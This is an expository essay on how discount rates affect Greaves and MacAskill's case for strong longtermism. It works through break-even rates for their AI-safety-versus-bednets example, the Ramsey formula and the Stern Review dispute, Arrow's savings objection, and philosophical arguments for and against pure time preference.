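# Discounting the Future and the Case for Strong Longtermism

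## What strong longtermism claims and what a discount rate does to it

Discounting the future means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. Governments do this when they weigh the cost of a sea wall or a carbon tax against benefits decades away, and the discount rate they choose can decide whether they go ahead with it. The rate matters far more over thousands of years, so discounting has become an issue for longtermism, a family of views in moral philosophy that give special importance to making the far future go well. The boldest of these is strong longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, define it as the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future.

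People may discount future benefits for any of three reasons. First, later generations will probably be richer, so an extra pound will do less for them. Second, well-being might matter less in itself when it comes later. Third, a catastrophe might end humanity before the benefit arrives. Greaves and MacAskill single out the second as one their argument could hardly withstand.

### The thesis in two versions

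The axiological version is about how good our options are. It covers only "the most important decision situations facing agents today", and claims that in these situations, every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future means everything after some surprisingly distant date, for which Greaves and MacAskill suggest 100 years from now. They judge options by the information available at the time of choice, and measure benefits against a baseline in which the money does no good at all.

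They have in mind a society deciding how to spend money on any cause it likes, an individual doing the same, and an individual choosing a career. Strong longtermism can be true even if it holds for no other choices.

To establish the axiological version, "The Case for Strong Longtermism" compares the most good one can do for the far future without net harm in the near future with the most good one can do in the near future. If the far-future figure is many times the near-future figure, the thesis follows. The paper proves this in an appendix, setting aside options that do net near-term harm. The argument therefore depends on the ratio between the two figures, and a discount rate lowers that ratio by shrinking the far-future figure.

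The deontic version concerns what we ought to do. Greaves and MacAskill hold that, in the same situations, we ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. Their argument allows for moral theories on which we need not always do what is best. Even so, they say, we ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal is at stake, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, and no serious moral constraint forbids it. They combine this premise with the axiological thesis to reach the deontic one. A discount rate high enough to defeat the axiological thesis would therefore also defeat their argument for the deontic thesis.

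### Bednets and catastrophes

Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for near-future benefits is distributing insecticide-treated bednets in malarial regions, which saves a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treat this figure as a rough upper bound on what $100 can do in the near future, though they grant that something more speculative might do better. They leave out any long-run knock-on effects of the nets.

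The far-future side requires an estimate of how many people are still to come. Greaves and MacAskill use scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years, about as long as comparable species last, with ten billion lives a century, there will be 10¹⁴ future lives. If it spreads through the Solar System, the figure is 10²⁷, and a civilisation of digital minds across the Milky Way would reach 10⁴⁵. Because even a small credence in the largest scenarios dominates the expected number, they think any reasonable estimate of it is at least 10²⁴. They acknowledge that readers might distrust a conclusion that depends on tiny credences in science-fictional futures, so they repeat the calculation with a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and with a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ that gives no credence to space settlement or digital minds.

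Their strongest example is work on the safety of artificial intelligence. They assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction over the coming century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. The spending would therefore cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. On that basis, $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives on the main estimate, a million on the low estimate, and 100 on the restricted estimate.

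Even the last figure is 4,000 times the bednet benchmark. But on the restricted estimate, which assumes 10¹⁴ future lives, AI safety is the only one of the paper's examples that beats bednets. Spending $100 on finding asteroids yields 0.00003 lives, and spending it on preparing for pandemics yields 0.02.

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that nobody has hard data for the AI inputs, and they give a set of numbers on which their argument fails. If 10¹⁴ lives are still at stake, but the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001% and $1 billion removes 0.001% of that risk, then $100 saves 0.001 lives, fewer than it would save if spent on bednets. They call that combination of numbers unreasonable, but admit that the matter is contentious.

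### Factors, rates and pure time preference

A discount factor is the weight that a benefit at a later time carries relative to the same benefit now. A discount rate is the proportional rate at which that weight falls each year. If the rate is constant at δ, the factor after t years is e^(−δt). At 1% a year, the weight is 0.37 after a century, about 1 in 22,000 after 1,000 years, and about 2 in a billion after 2,000 years.

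It matters greatly whether a discount rate applies to money or to well-being. Economists usually discount money, or the consumption it buys. The rate of pure time preference, written δ, is the yearly rate at which well-being itself loses weight only because it comes later. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) explain that a pound now is worth more than a pound in ten years because we expect to be richer by then, and an extra pound does less for richer people. Joy and sadness do not lose value in that way.

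They also offer a choice between saving one person from torture ten years from now and saving two people from torture a hundred years from now, with no other consequences. They think one should clearly save the two. Under pure time preference, the answer depends on the rate. Any δ above about 0.77% a year more than halves the weight of the later suffering over the 90 years between the dates, so one should save the one person instead.

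### "Near-essential"

In one section of the 2021 paper, Greaves and MacAskill vary their moral assumptions to see which ones matter. They conclude that some form of the argument still works with aversion to risk, with extra weight for the worse off, and with theories of population ethics on which extinction is no great loss because it leaves nobody worse off. The exception is δ, the rate of pure time preference. They write that a zero rate is "near-essential" and that the argument would not go through with "even a modest positive rate".

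Their defence of the zero rate in that paper is short. They report that the consensus for it is "almost universal among moral philosophers" and reasonably widespread among economists. In a note they mention partiality, the idea that we may give extra weight to our own contemporaries, but doubt that it would justify enough discounting to matter. At the end they list the weakest points of their case as the cost-effectiveness figures, our cluelessness about distant effects, and the worry that it is fanatical to chase tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. They do not list δ. They seem to regard the zero rate as a premise that is essential to their case and unlikely to be overturned.

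Greaves and MacAskill never say in 2021 how large a "modest" rate is. They were more explicit in the September 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, which started from the assumption that all consequences matter equally, whenever they occur. They wrote that if one accepted a positive rate, the argument "would not get off the ground". As an illustration, they said that at a rate of 1%, in a world whose population and average well-being stay constant for ever, all the discounted well-being after year 100 amounts to only about one third of the discounted well-being in the next century.

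The figure is slightly off. The infinite future after year 100 holds 37% of the total, or 58% of what the next century holds. The error matters little, but the comparison is a poor test of the thesis anyway, because the thesis depends on how much good $100 can do in each period. The 2019 draft acknowledges that its calculation is about total well-being, and adds only that "similar considerations" apply to the differences one could make. They apply less well than that suggests. At δ = 0.1%, the period after year 100 still holds 90% of all discounted well-being, yet the AI example loses nearly all of its force, as the arithmetic below shows.

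Much else changed between the two drafts:

| | 2019 draft | 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the thesis | "a wide class of decision situations" | the most important decision situations |
| Test for the best option | It lies in a fairly small subset of options that are best for the long run | Near-best options are near-best for the far future and do much more good there |
| Main chooser | A philanthropist with $10,000 | A society spending its resources |
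| Expected future lives | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴, 10¹⁸ or 10¹⁴ |
| Bednets | $3,500 per life | $4,000 per life |
| AI safety, lives per $100 | 1,000 | 10¹², 10⁶ or 100 |
| Zero δ | Founding assumption, with a 1% illustration | "Near-essential" assumption, with no illustration |

The narrower scope makes the thesis easier to defend, and the restricted estimate lets a sceptic about space travel follow the whole argument. Neither change makes the argument less dependent on δ. The essay was published as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. The headline thesis, at least, has the same wording in the 2021 version as in one dated 2023, which Greaves and Tarsney quote in another chapter of the book, *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*.

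### Where the AI example breaks even

Greaves and MacAskill did not work out how high δ could go before the bednets overtook AI safety. Their paper gives every input needed except the dates at which future people live, so this report does the calculation below using an assumption about those dates.

Take the restricted estimate in its simplest form, 10¹⁴ lives spread evenly over a million years, or 100 million a year. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion. So it buys 0.0001 expected lives for every year that the future lasts. Now discount each year's lives at δ and count only those after year 100, since that is where the far future begins. The total is very nearly

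0.0001 × e^(−100δ) / δ lives per $100.

The term e^(−100δ) is the weight left at the end of the first century. Dividing it by δ gives the sum of the shrinking weights of all later years. In effect, δ replaces the million-year future with one that lasts 1/δ years, which is 1,000 years at a rate of 0.1% and 100 years at 1%.

| δ per year | Weight of a life in 100 years | Weight of a life in 1,000 years | AI safety, lives per $100 |
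|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 0.3% | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 0.004 |

The break-even rate, at which far-future benefits only match those of the bednets, is about 0.3% a year. That is already very low compared with ordinary impatience, but it overstates the highest rate compatible with strong longtermism, because Greaves and MacAskill need far-future benefits to be many times greater. If "many times" means at least ten, δ has to stay below about 0.04%.

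The result scales with the other inputs, and Greaves and MacAskill describe theirs as highly conservative. If $1 billion buys ten times as much safety as they assume, the last column is multiplied by ten, and AI safety spending does slightly better than bednets even at a 1% discount rate. To do ten times better than bednets at that rate, though, it would have to be almost seventy times as effective as they assume.

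### Size and timing

The restricted estimate leaves out the enormous futures that drive the main estimate. Whether those futures outweigh the effect of a small δ depends on when the people in them live.

The total number of future lives is all that matters when δ is zero, but it can be nearly useless as a guide when δ is positive. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate their low estimate, 10¹⁸ lives, as a one-in-a-billion credence in the Solar System scenario, which has 10¹⁷ lives a year for ten billion years. That works out to an expected 100 million lives a year, the same annual figure as in the restricted estimate. The low estimate is 10,000 times larger only because it runs for 10,000 times as long, and even a 0.01% rate discounts the lives in that extra time to almost nothing. At δ = 1%, $100 still yields only 0.004 lives, even assuming the settlement has reached its full size a century from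 now. Newberry's scenario of digital minds on Earth also has 10¹⁸ lives, but has them at a rate of 10¹² a year for a million years. If that world begins in year 100, $100 yields 37 lives at the same 1%.

A more generous credence in space settlement leads to the same place. Suppose there is a 1% chance of 10¹⁷ lives a year throughout the Solar System. Undiscounted, $100 of AI safety is then worth some ten trillion lives, and it makes no odds whether the settlement starts in one millennium or the next. At δ = 1% it makes all the difference:

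- If those lives begin in 1,000 years, $100 yields about 4.5 lives, 180 times the bednet figure.
- If they begin in 2,000 years, it yields about 0.0002, less than a hundredth of the bednet figure.

The break-even point falls a little after year 1,500. A larger population moves it little, because at a 1% annual discount rate every 230 years of delay cancels a tenfold increase in population. Newberry's digital version of the Solar System has 10,000 times as many lives a year, but this moves the break-even point only to about year 2,400.

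In *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)*, posted on an effective altruism forum, MichaelA (2021) objected to the 2019 wording, arguing that strong longtermism is compatible with a positive δ if δ is low enough. How low depends on how much more value we can influence in the future than in the present, and on how quickly our foresight worsens the further ahead we look. MichaelA also suggested changing the 1% illustration so that well-being per year grows faster than 1%, perhaps for 10,000 years.

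MichaelA is plainly right about low rates. At 0.01%, the AI example still yields forty times as many lives as the bednets, even without space settlement or digital minds. The point about growth is also sound, but 10,000 years is far too long. Growth of 1% a year for that long multiplies well-being by about 10⁴³. If the growth came from population, the result would be many orders of magnitude larger than what Newberry thinks digital minds could reach across the entire Milky Way. A shorter boom is more plausible. The population might grow at 1% a year for about 920 years, from ten billion lives a century to the 10¹⁴ a century that Newberry allows for digital minds on Earth, and then stop growing. In that case, with δ also at 1%, $100 of AI safety yields about 0.09 lives, nearly four times what the bednets achieve.

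Greaves and MacAskill's later phrase, "a modest positive rate", is more defensible than their 2019 claim, but it needs a number. If modest means 1%, they are right on their own cautious figures, but wrong if one gives real credence to a vast population within about the next 1,500 years. If it means 0.01%, they concede too much. A longtermist who accepts 1% and still favours AI safety is no longer relying on the millions of years that made the case seem so strong, because almost all the remaining value falls within the next two or three thousand years.

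## Discounting for growth: the Ramsey formula and the Stern Review

Economists who write about climate change have often used discount rates of 4% to 6% a year, far above the roughly 0.3% at which spending on AI safety does only as much good as spending on bednets. But the economists' rates apply to money and come mostly from expected economic growth.

### From diminishing returns to a discount rate

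Suppose one person consumes £10,000 worth of goods a year and another consumes £40,000. An extra pound does more for the poorer person. To calculate how much more, economists usually assume that one more unit of consumption adds c^(−η) to the well-being of someone who already consumes c. The elasticity, η, determines how steeply this gain falls as consumption rises. The extra pound does four times as much for the poorer person if η = 1, sixteen times as much if η = 2, and sixty-four times as much if η = 3.

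If consumption per person grows at 2% a year, it quadruples in about 70 years. The average person today is then in the position of the poorer of the pair, and the average person 70 years from now in that of the richer. The discount rate follows in four steps:

1. After t years of growth at rate g, consumption per person has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gt).
2. An extra unit then adds (c₀e^(gt))^(−η) to well-being, which is e^(−ηgt) times what it adds now.
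3. If well-being itself loses weight at the rate δ, the gain also shrinks by a factor of e^(−δt).
4. Multiplying the two factors gives e^(−(δ + ηg)t), so the weight on extra consumption falls at the rate r = δ + ηg.

Economists call this the Ramsey formula, after Frank Ramsey, who published a theory of national saving in 1928. With η = 2 and δ = 1%, growth cuts the value of a pound 70 years from now to a sixteenth, and pure time preference halves it again, to about 1/32. If nobody were going to get richer, only pure time preference would reduce the pound's value, to about half.

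The value of η is harder to settle. *Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves 2017) describes a thought experiment by the economist Arthur Okun in which money is carried from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket. If £40,000 is taken from someone who has £100,000, and three quarters of it leaks away before reaching someone who has £20,000, they end up with £60,000 and £30,000. Anyone who thinks this is neither better nor worse than before is committed to an η of about 1.2. Studies of how people buy insurance suggest 2 to 4. Assuming the government wanted every taxpayer to give up the same amount of well-being, British income tax implied 1.97 in 1973–4 and 1.3 to 1.4 in the late 1990s.

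Disagreement over η affects the discount rate, r, more than disagreement over δ. *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting* (Mintz-Woo 2021) gives the usual range of η as 0.5 to 4 and that of δ as 0 to 1.5% a year. With 2% growth, moving from the bottom to the top of each range raises r by seven percentage points for η and 1.5 for δ. Mintz-Woo points out that philosophers have nevertheless written mostly about δ.

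### The Stern Review and its critics

The dispute became famous through the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned from the economist Nicholas Stern. It called for immediate, deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Most other economists who had modelled the problem, including William Nordhaus of Yale, preferred to start with small cuts and deepen them over time. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, traced Stern's conclusion mainly to a very low discount rate.

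| | δ | η | g | r | Present value of $1 trillion of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $247 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% | $6.7 billion |
| Weitzman | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | $2.5 billion |

Weitzman gives both Stern's inputs and his own "trio of twos", his rough guess at what most economists would accept. The Nordhaus figures come from a preprint of Greaves's survey, *Discounting for climate change*, which credits them to Nordhaus's 2008 book. Stern rejected pure time preference, or discounting for impatience, and his 0.1% is a small allowance for the chance that humanity goes extinct.

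Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates differ by 3.6 percentage points, and δ accounts for only 0.9 of that. The other 2.7 points come from the growth term, which is 1.3% for Stern and 4% for Nordhaus. With Stern's δ and his own growth term, Nordhaus would have discounted at 4.1% and valued the trillion dollars of damage at about $17 billion. With Nordhaus's δ, Stern would have discounted at 2.3% and valued the damage at $100 billion. Weitzman notes that δ = 0 also yields a rate of 6% if η is 3 and growth is 2%, so even the highest rate in the table is compatible with treating all generations impartially.

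Official practice in the 2000s bears this out. The British Treasury's 2003 guidance combined δ = 1.5% with η = 1 and 2% growth, which gives a rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years of a project. (Greaves's table prints 4.5%, apparently a slip.) France's 2005 Lebègue Report set δ at zero but η at 2, which gave a higher rate, 4%. Both used lower rates for the more distant future. The French rate fell to 2% after 30 years, and the British rate was 2% for years 126 to 200.

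Weitzman uses a simple test to show how strongly the case for a policy depends on η. The test is whether to give up 1% of GDP now to prevent damage worth 5% of GDP a century from now. Damage that stays at a fixed share of GDP grows with the economy, which offsets part of the discounting, so the ratio of benefit to cost is 5e^(100(g − r)). Stern's inputs give a ratio of 4.5, and the trio of twos gives about 0.1. At η = 1 growth cancels out, leaving only δ, and Weitzman accuses Stern of biasing the result by choosing that value. The complaint has some merit, since keeping Stern's δ but taking η = 2 and 2% growth lowers the ratio to 0.6, and the policy fails the test.

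In response to an example in which Nordhaus used η = 3, Stern and his colleague Taylor asked whether he also favoured huge transfers from rich to poor today (quoted in Beard and Kaczmarek, *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*). At η = 3, taking money from a rich person to help someone with a fifth of the resources is worthwhile even if more than 99% of it is lost along the way, because a pound does 5³, or 125, times as much good for the poorer person. The challenge is fair, but it is awkward for Stern too. At his η of 1, the transfer would still be worthwhile if almost 80% were lost, and no government redistributes on anything like that scale.

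The simple formula also exaggerates how far a high η favours delay, because it treats everyone alive at a given time as equally rich and ignores risk. Greaves explains that, in a fuller model, a high η would also put extra weight on damage to people who are still poor when the damage comes, and on futures in which growth has failed. Either adjustment could strengthen the case for cutting emissions.

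### Should markets or voters set the rate?

Nordhaus argued that Stern should not have chosen r at all, because the discount rate on goods is the real return on capital, which one can observe. He cited figures of around 6%. Greaves sets out Nordhaus's check that Stern's parameters are consistent with observed returns. Even if the observed rate were only 4%, Stern's η and growth rate would require a δ of 2.7%. If Stern kept δ = 0.1%, he would need an η of 3.

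The best argument for market rates is opportunity cost. At 5%, $20 billion grows to almost $3 trillion in a century. If a government would otherwise have invested the $20 billion, and later governments would have left the fund alone, then spending it to prevent $1 trillion of damage leaves their descendants worse off. Greaves replies that this compares one way of providing for the future with another, whereas the Ramsey rate is for deciding whether to provide for the future at all or consume the money now. A project can be better than consumption but worse than some other investment. Where market returns exceed the Ramsey rate, society is saving too little.

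Market returns are also a poor measure of what an investment does for society. The owners of a coal plant do not deduct the harm from its smoke when they calculate their profits. Stern returned to this theme in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2* (2014), where he blamed errors in the standard approach partly on economists' neglect of problems with market information and partly on their inattention to how large the damage might be.

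Nordhaus also had a political objection. He accused Stern of taking "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner" and called this approach "Government House utilitarianism", a jibe about colonial governors who think they know best. Weitzman likewise called the choice of δ paternalistic, since the way people save and invest seems to show that they prefer earlier well-being. On this view, interest rates are like a vote if they reflect what the public will give up for the future.

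Greaves reports two replies from the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit. The first is that people's impatience about their own later well-being doesn't show how a government should treat the well-being of others. Much of the harm from burning coal falls on other people, unlike the harm from spending a pension early, which falls on the spender. The second reply, which the philosopher John Broome also makes, is that the objection misunderstands democracy. Stern overrode nobody by publishing a report for voters and politicians to debate before they decided anything.

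Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, also recounts Broome's objection that a policy based on present preferences disenfranchises future people. Tarsney regards the appeal to voters as a "shell game", because even if officials must do what voters want, we still have to ask what voters ought to want, and the arguments about δ are as good or bad as they were before. That seems right. The democratic argument may show that a minister should not impose δ = 0 on an unwilling public, but it gives the public no reason to oppose δ = 0.

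Market returns probably do not reveal the public's preferences. *Discounting Nordhaus* uses classical growth theory, in which the Ramsey formula describes how capitalists save. On that theory, a planner who infers δ and η from the return on capital adopts the capitalists' preferences.

### Arrow's objection: too much saving

The economist Kenneth Arrow objected to δ = 0 on the ground that it would require the present generation to make enormous sacrifices. A simple model shows why. Let all output come from capital, and let each unit of capital yield a constant return R every year. If society saves a fraction s of its output, its capital grows at the rate sR, and so does its consumption. Saving is at its best level when the return on the last pound saved equals the rate at which society discounts consumption, so that R = δ + ηg. Putting sR in place of g gives

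s = (R − δ) / (ηR).

When δ is zero, the savings rate s is 1/η, whatever the return R. At η = 1.5, society should save two thirds of its income, and Greaves reports that Arrow arrived at a slightly higher figure. With the same η, a δ of 2% and a 4% return would lower the savings rate to one third. Stern's inputs of η = 1 and δ = 0.1% give a far worse result, since at the same 4% return the formula prescribes saving 97.5% of income.

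Economists who want to keep δ at zero can raise η. At η = 3 the saving rate falls to one third, which is high but imaginable. This answers Arrow's objection but does not help Stern, because η = 3 with 2% growth raises the discount rate on consumption back to 6%.

A better reply is that the model leaves out technical progress. In the model, saving is the only way to become richer, whereas in modern growth theory technology drives long-run growth. Suppose it does, and that the owners of capital receive a share α of output Y. Their income is αY, so if the return on capital is R, the capital stock must be αY/R. For that stock to grow at rate g, society must save a fraction αg/R of output. If δ = 0, R = ηg at the optimal level of saving, so this fraction is α/η. If α is one third and η is 1.5, society should save 22% of its income. The same formula gives Arrow's two thirds when α = 1, which means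 that labour earns nothing.

Other critics of Arrow separate value from duty. The claim that later well-being is worth as much as present well-being concerns which outcomes are better. It implies a duty to bring about the best outcome, however much we must sacrifice, only with a further premise. Greaves notes that Cowen and Parfit, among others, think Arrow's objection is really to that premise. Tarsney compares global poverty. Most of us deny that we must give away nearly everything we own, but we do not conclude that suffering matters less the farther away it is. An American donor should still prefer preventing two cases of malaria in Ethiopia to preventing one in Belize. Tarsney thinks we should decide how much we are prepared to sacrifice and then do as much good as we can with it, regardless of the century in which people benefit.

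Greaves thinks the comparison with poverty is imperfect in one respect. Saving for the future means giving to people who will probably be richer than we are, so resenting the sacrifice is more natural. Tarsney accepts this difference but points out that it belongs in the ηg term and doesn't support a positive δ.

Discounting is an unreliable way to prevent excessive saving. With η = 1 and δ = 0, the formula implies that society should save everything for ever, so nobody ever enjoys the proceeds. Tarsney illustrates the problem with someone in Hell who holds a day pass to Heaven that doubles in value each day they wait to use it. Discounting at 51% a day makes it better to leave now, but if the pass triples in value each day instead, waiting is better again. Someone who discounts at that rate would also accept one day in Heaven now followed by eternity in Hell.

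Arrow's argument largely does not apply to strong longtermism. The axiological version concerns which use of a given sum does the most good, whatever its size. Greaves and MacAskill's argument for the deontic version applies only where the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor.

### Lives, well-being and the end of growth

Growth discounting does not threaten the axiological thesis by shrinking the far-future benefits that Greaves and MacAskill count. They count lives, and an extra year of life is a different sort of benefit from an extra pound.

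Tarsney imagines someone who lives for 100 years on $50,000 a year and gets 100 units of well-being from each year. Cutting consumption to $40,000 a year costs this person $1 million over a lifetime and reduces each year's well-being to 90 units, for a total loss of 1,000. Dying at 80 also costs $1 million of consumption, but the loss of well-being is 2,000 units. Diminishing returns make the first loss smaller, because the last $10,000 of each year's consumption adds the least well-being, but they don't reduce the loss from dying early.

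Putting a monetary price on lives does not change this, if one does it consistently. As people get richer, each pound matters less to them, so they will give up more pounds for the same reduction in their risk of death. If a life contains the same well-being whenever someone lives it, its price rises at the rate ηg. Discounting that price at δ + ηg therefore discounts the life itself at δ. Growth may even strengthen the case for longtermism, since richer people probably have better lives, and extinction would then destroy more well-being.

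Tarsney argues more broadly that the growth term is accurate only under conditions that have never come close to holding for any length of time. These include steady growth at the same rate everywhere, equal consumption within each generation, stable relative prices, and policies that make only small changes. He grants that every useful model simplifies, but thinks this one misleads because the worst effects of climate change, such as deaths, lost species and a risk of extinction, are not small reductions in the consumption of rich people. Weitzman is sceptical of Stern's discount rate but reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks we should regard spending on climate mainly as insurance against a small chance of a catastrophe for which ordinary savings could hardly compensate.

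Growth discounting does count heavily against one kind of longtermist project: making people in the far future richer. After 1,000 years of growth at 2%, consumption per person would be almost 500 million times what it is now, and at η = 1 an extra pound would do less good by the same factor. A philanthropist who wants to help people then would do better to make sure that they exist, or that they live under decent institutions, than to leave them money.

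Even that calculation assumes that growth continues. If consumption falls instead, g and the growth term are negative, and Mintz-Woo notes that the whole discount rate can then be negative, which gives later consumption more weight than our own. Growth of 2% also cannot last nearly as long as longtermists hope humanity will. Over 10,000 years it would multiply consumption per person by about 10⁸⁷, and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Once growth stops, only δ can further reduce the weight on extra consumption.

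## Pure time preference: should well-being count for less because it comes later?

Growth eventually ends, but a constant δ keeps reducing the weight of well-being for as long as anyone is alive. At 1% a year, one death now outweighs about 22,000 deaths in 1,000 years. Cowen and Parfit's *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992) gives the example of someone who learns at 21 that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted an extra helping of dessert one evening. Cleopatra lived more than 2,000 years ago, so at 1% a year one death in her time would have outweighed about 800 million in ours.

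### From Sidgwick to Parfit

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* that, from a universal point of view, the time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. He made an exception only for the greater uncertainty of our effects on posterity. The economist Arthur Pigou later blamed discounting on a defect in our "telescopic faculty", which makes future pleasures look smaller than they will be. In the 1928 paper behind the Ramsey formula, Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of imagination.

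Beard and Kaczmarek suspect that Ramsey was repeating the orthodoxy of the day. In an essay published posthumously in 1931, he wrote that he saw the world in perspective, with human beings in the foreground and the stars as small as threepenny bits. He saw time the same way. Everything will die one day, he wrote, but the present value of that "at compound discount is almost nothing".

Nordhaus dismissed Stern's near-zero rate as a product of British utilitarianism. But John Rawls, probably the best-known critic of utilitarianism in the twentieth century, also saw no grounds for pure time preference. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen makes this point against Nordhaus in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿* (2019), which goes on to defend a form of discounting.

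In Appendix F of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit examined six supposed reasons for discounting and argued that each concerns something other than time. If later benefits are less certain, we should discount for improbability. If their recipients will be richer, we should discount for wealth, and if we owe more to people close to us, we should give weight to the relationship. Time correlates only roughly with these things, so a discount rate based on time gives the wrong answer when the correlation fails. For example, some people in a rich future will be poorer than we are, and Parfit thought it wrong to neglect them because their contemporaries are rich. He pointed out that distance in space also correlates with many things that matter morally, yet nobody proposes to discount the effects of our acts by a fixed percentage per yard.

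Beard and Kaczmarek reply that rich people in the future can help the poor of their own time. Helping today's poor would have been a heavy burden for a Victorian, whereas Jeff Bezos could do far more for them and still be extremely well off. That may be fair, but it concerns who can best afford to help, so Parfit could accept it without discounting for time. Greene (2023), in *Social bias, not time bias*, argues similarly to Parfit that discounting the welfare of future people is better understood as a bias between people than as a bias about time.

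Discounting later well-being is easier to defend within one person's life than across generations. If what matters is satisfying people's preferences, someone's wish to have a pleasure sooner counts like any other wish, even if it is irrational. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) points out that this defence fails between generations, because no single person's preference covers both sides of the trade.

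### Three arguments for a zero rate

The argument from impartiality has two premises: the value of well-being depends only on morally relevant facts, and its date is not one of them. Greaves gives the example of curing a headache. If the sufferer's psychology, circumstances and deserts are the same, it is hard to see why the cure should be worth more in one year than in another. The argument is persuasive, but its second premise is so close to the conclusion that it is unlikely to convince anyone who doubts that conclusion.

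The philosopher Simon Caney defends impartiality by saying that a person's place in time cannot raise or lower their moral status. Mogensen answers that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else, without thinking that other people have a lower moral status. Similarly, we might have reason to care less about later people even though their well-being is worth just as much.

Cowen's argument relies on the Pareto principle, under which an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next. She would be slightly better off in the next, and the choice affects nobody else. By the Pareto principle, it is better if she lives later. But suppose her life would contain 100 units of well-being now and 110 a century later. At δ = 1%, the later life counts for only about 40, so discounting favours the earlier one. Lowering δ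 doesn't remove the conflict, because at any positive rate discounting still favours the earlier life if Sarah's gain from living later is small enough.

A frozen embryo could make the case real, though it sounds contrived because people owe their existence to particular parents at a particular time. Cowen's argument seems to be the best of the three against the claim that later well-being is worth less, but it is much weaker against discounting based on partiality. An embryo has the same parents whenever a doctor thaws it, so people who favour their close kin need not prefer that Sarah live earlier.

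The remaining argument is a dilemma about the past. If δ applies to the past as well as the future, past deaths count as worse than present ones, which is as absurd as in Cleopatra's case. If δ applies only to the future, the weights shift as time passes, and people can change their ranking of two events without learning anything new.

Greaves illustrates the shift with Ben, who enjoys every doughnut equally but discounts future ones by 60% a day. On Monday he can choose one doughnut on Tuesday or two on Wednesday. He values the one at 0.4 of a doughnut and the two at 0.32, so he chooses the one. By Wednesday he no longer discounts either option and wishes he had chosen two, as he could have foreseen on Monday. This is milder than the usual inconsistency, in which people make a plan knowing they will try to abandon it. Ben still agrees with his choice on Tuesday and regrets it only afterwards,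 which a discounter could probably accept.

### Infinite futures

Some economists accept a positive δ because, without it, the total well-being in an infinite future can be infinite or undefined. For example, a future in which every generation has two units of well-being is plainly better than one in which every generation has one, but both totals are infinite, so we can't rank them by adding up well-being. Tjalling Koopmans in 1960 and Peter Diamond in 1965 proved that treating generations equally conflicts with other seemingly reasonable conditions for ranking infinite futures. With a positive δ and a cap on how much well-being any generation can have, every total is finite.

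The conflict depends partly on a continuity condition, roughly that very small changes in well-being should not abruptly change the ranking. Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that equal treatment is compatible with a complete ranking if one gives up this contested form of continuity. One can also reply that humanity will eventually die out, so the problem never arises in practice.

The economist Partha Dasgupta replies more simply that any positive rate is enough, however small. Greaves notes that a δ of 10⁻¹⁰⁰% a year would satisfy the theorems. A rate that low would make no detectable difference to the value of a settlement lasting ten billion years. The mathematics of infinity gives no support for a rate anywhere near 0.3% a year, at which the AI example only matches bednets.

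### Partiality towards nearer kin

Stern called partiality the "only ethical argument for positive δ" with any force, and Mogensen took his title from that phrase. The next generation are our children, or our nephews and nieces, and most people think we may favour them over strangers. We may also favour our grandchildren, though less strongly, and the tie weakens with each generation after that. Mogensen calls this discounting for kinship.

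One of Parfit's two objections to using kinship to justify a standard discount rate was that special relations make no difference when we inflict grave harms, so kinship could not justify discounting the deaths that our pollution causes. Mogensen replies that they make a great deal of difference. Many people would divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, but not if the one were their own child. He adds that large policies change who is born. On some views, a policy cannot harm people who would not have existed without it, provided that it leaves them no worse off than they would otherwise have been. Mogensen infers only that a special rule about inflicting harm is hard to apply to these people, not that their suffering is unimportant.

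Parfit also objected that the discount must level off, because we owe some concern even to complete strangers and should not give our own descendants less. Only the extra concern that comes from kinship fades. Mogensen accepts this and gives up the constant rate. A falling rate makes rankings change over time, which Broome considers incompatible with rational agency. But a society consists of different people in different centuries, with different loyalties. Mogensen sees no reason why they should all agree, since disagreement between people does not make any of them inconsistent.

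Mogensen then adds his own limit, that we should not value one of us above some number of remote descendants unless we would also value that person above the same number of living strangers. At a rate of 1.5%, compounded annually, one person now counts for as much as 1,710 people in 500 years. Putting a relative ahead of 1,710 living strangers strikes him as excessive clan loyalty. He suggests that the weight on our descendants should never fall below about 1/500.

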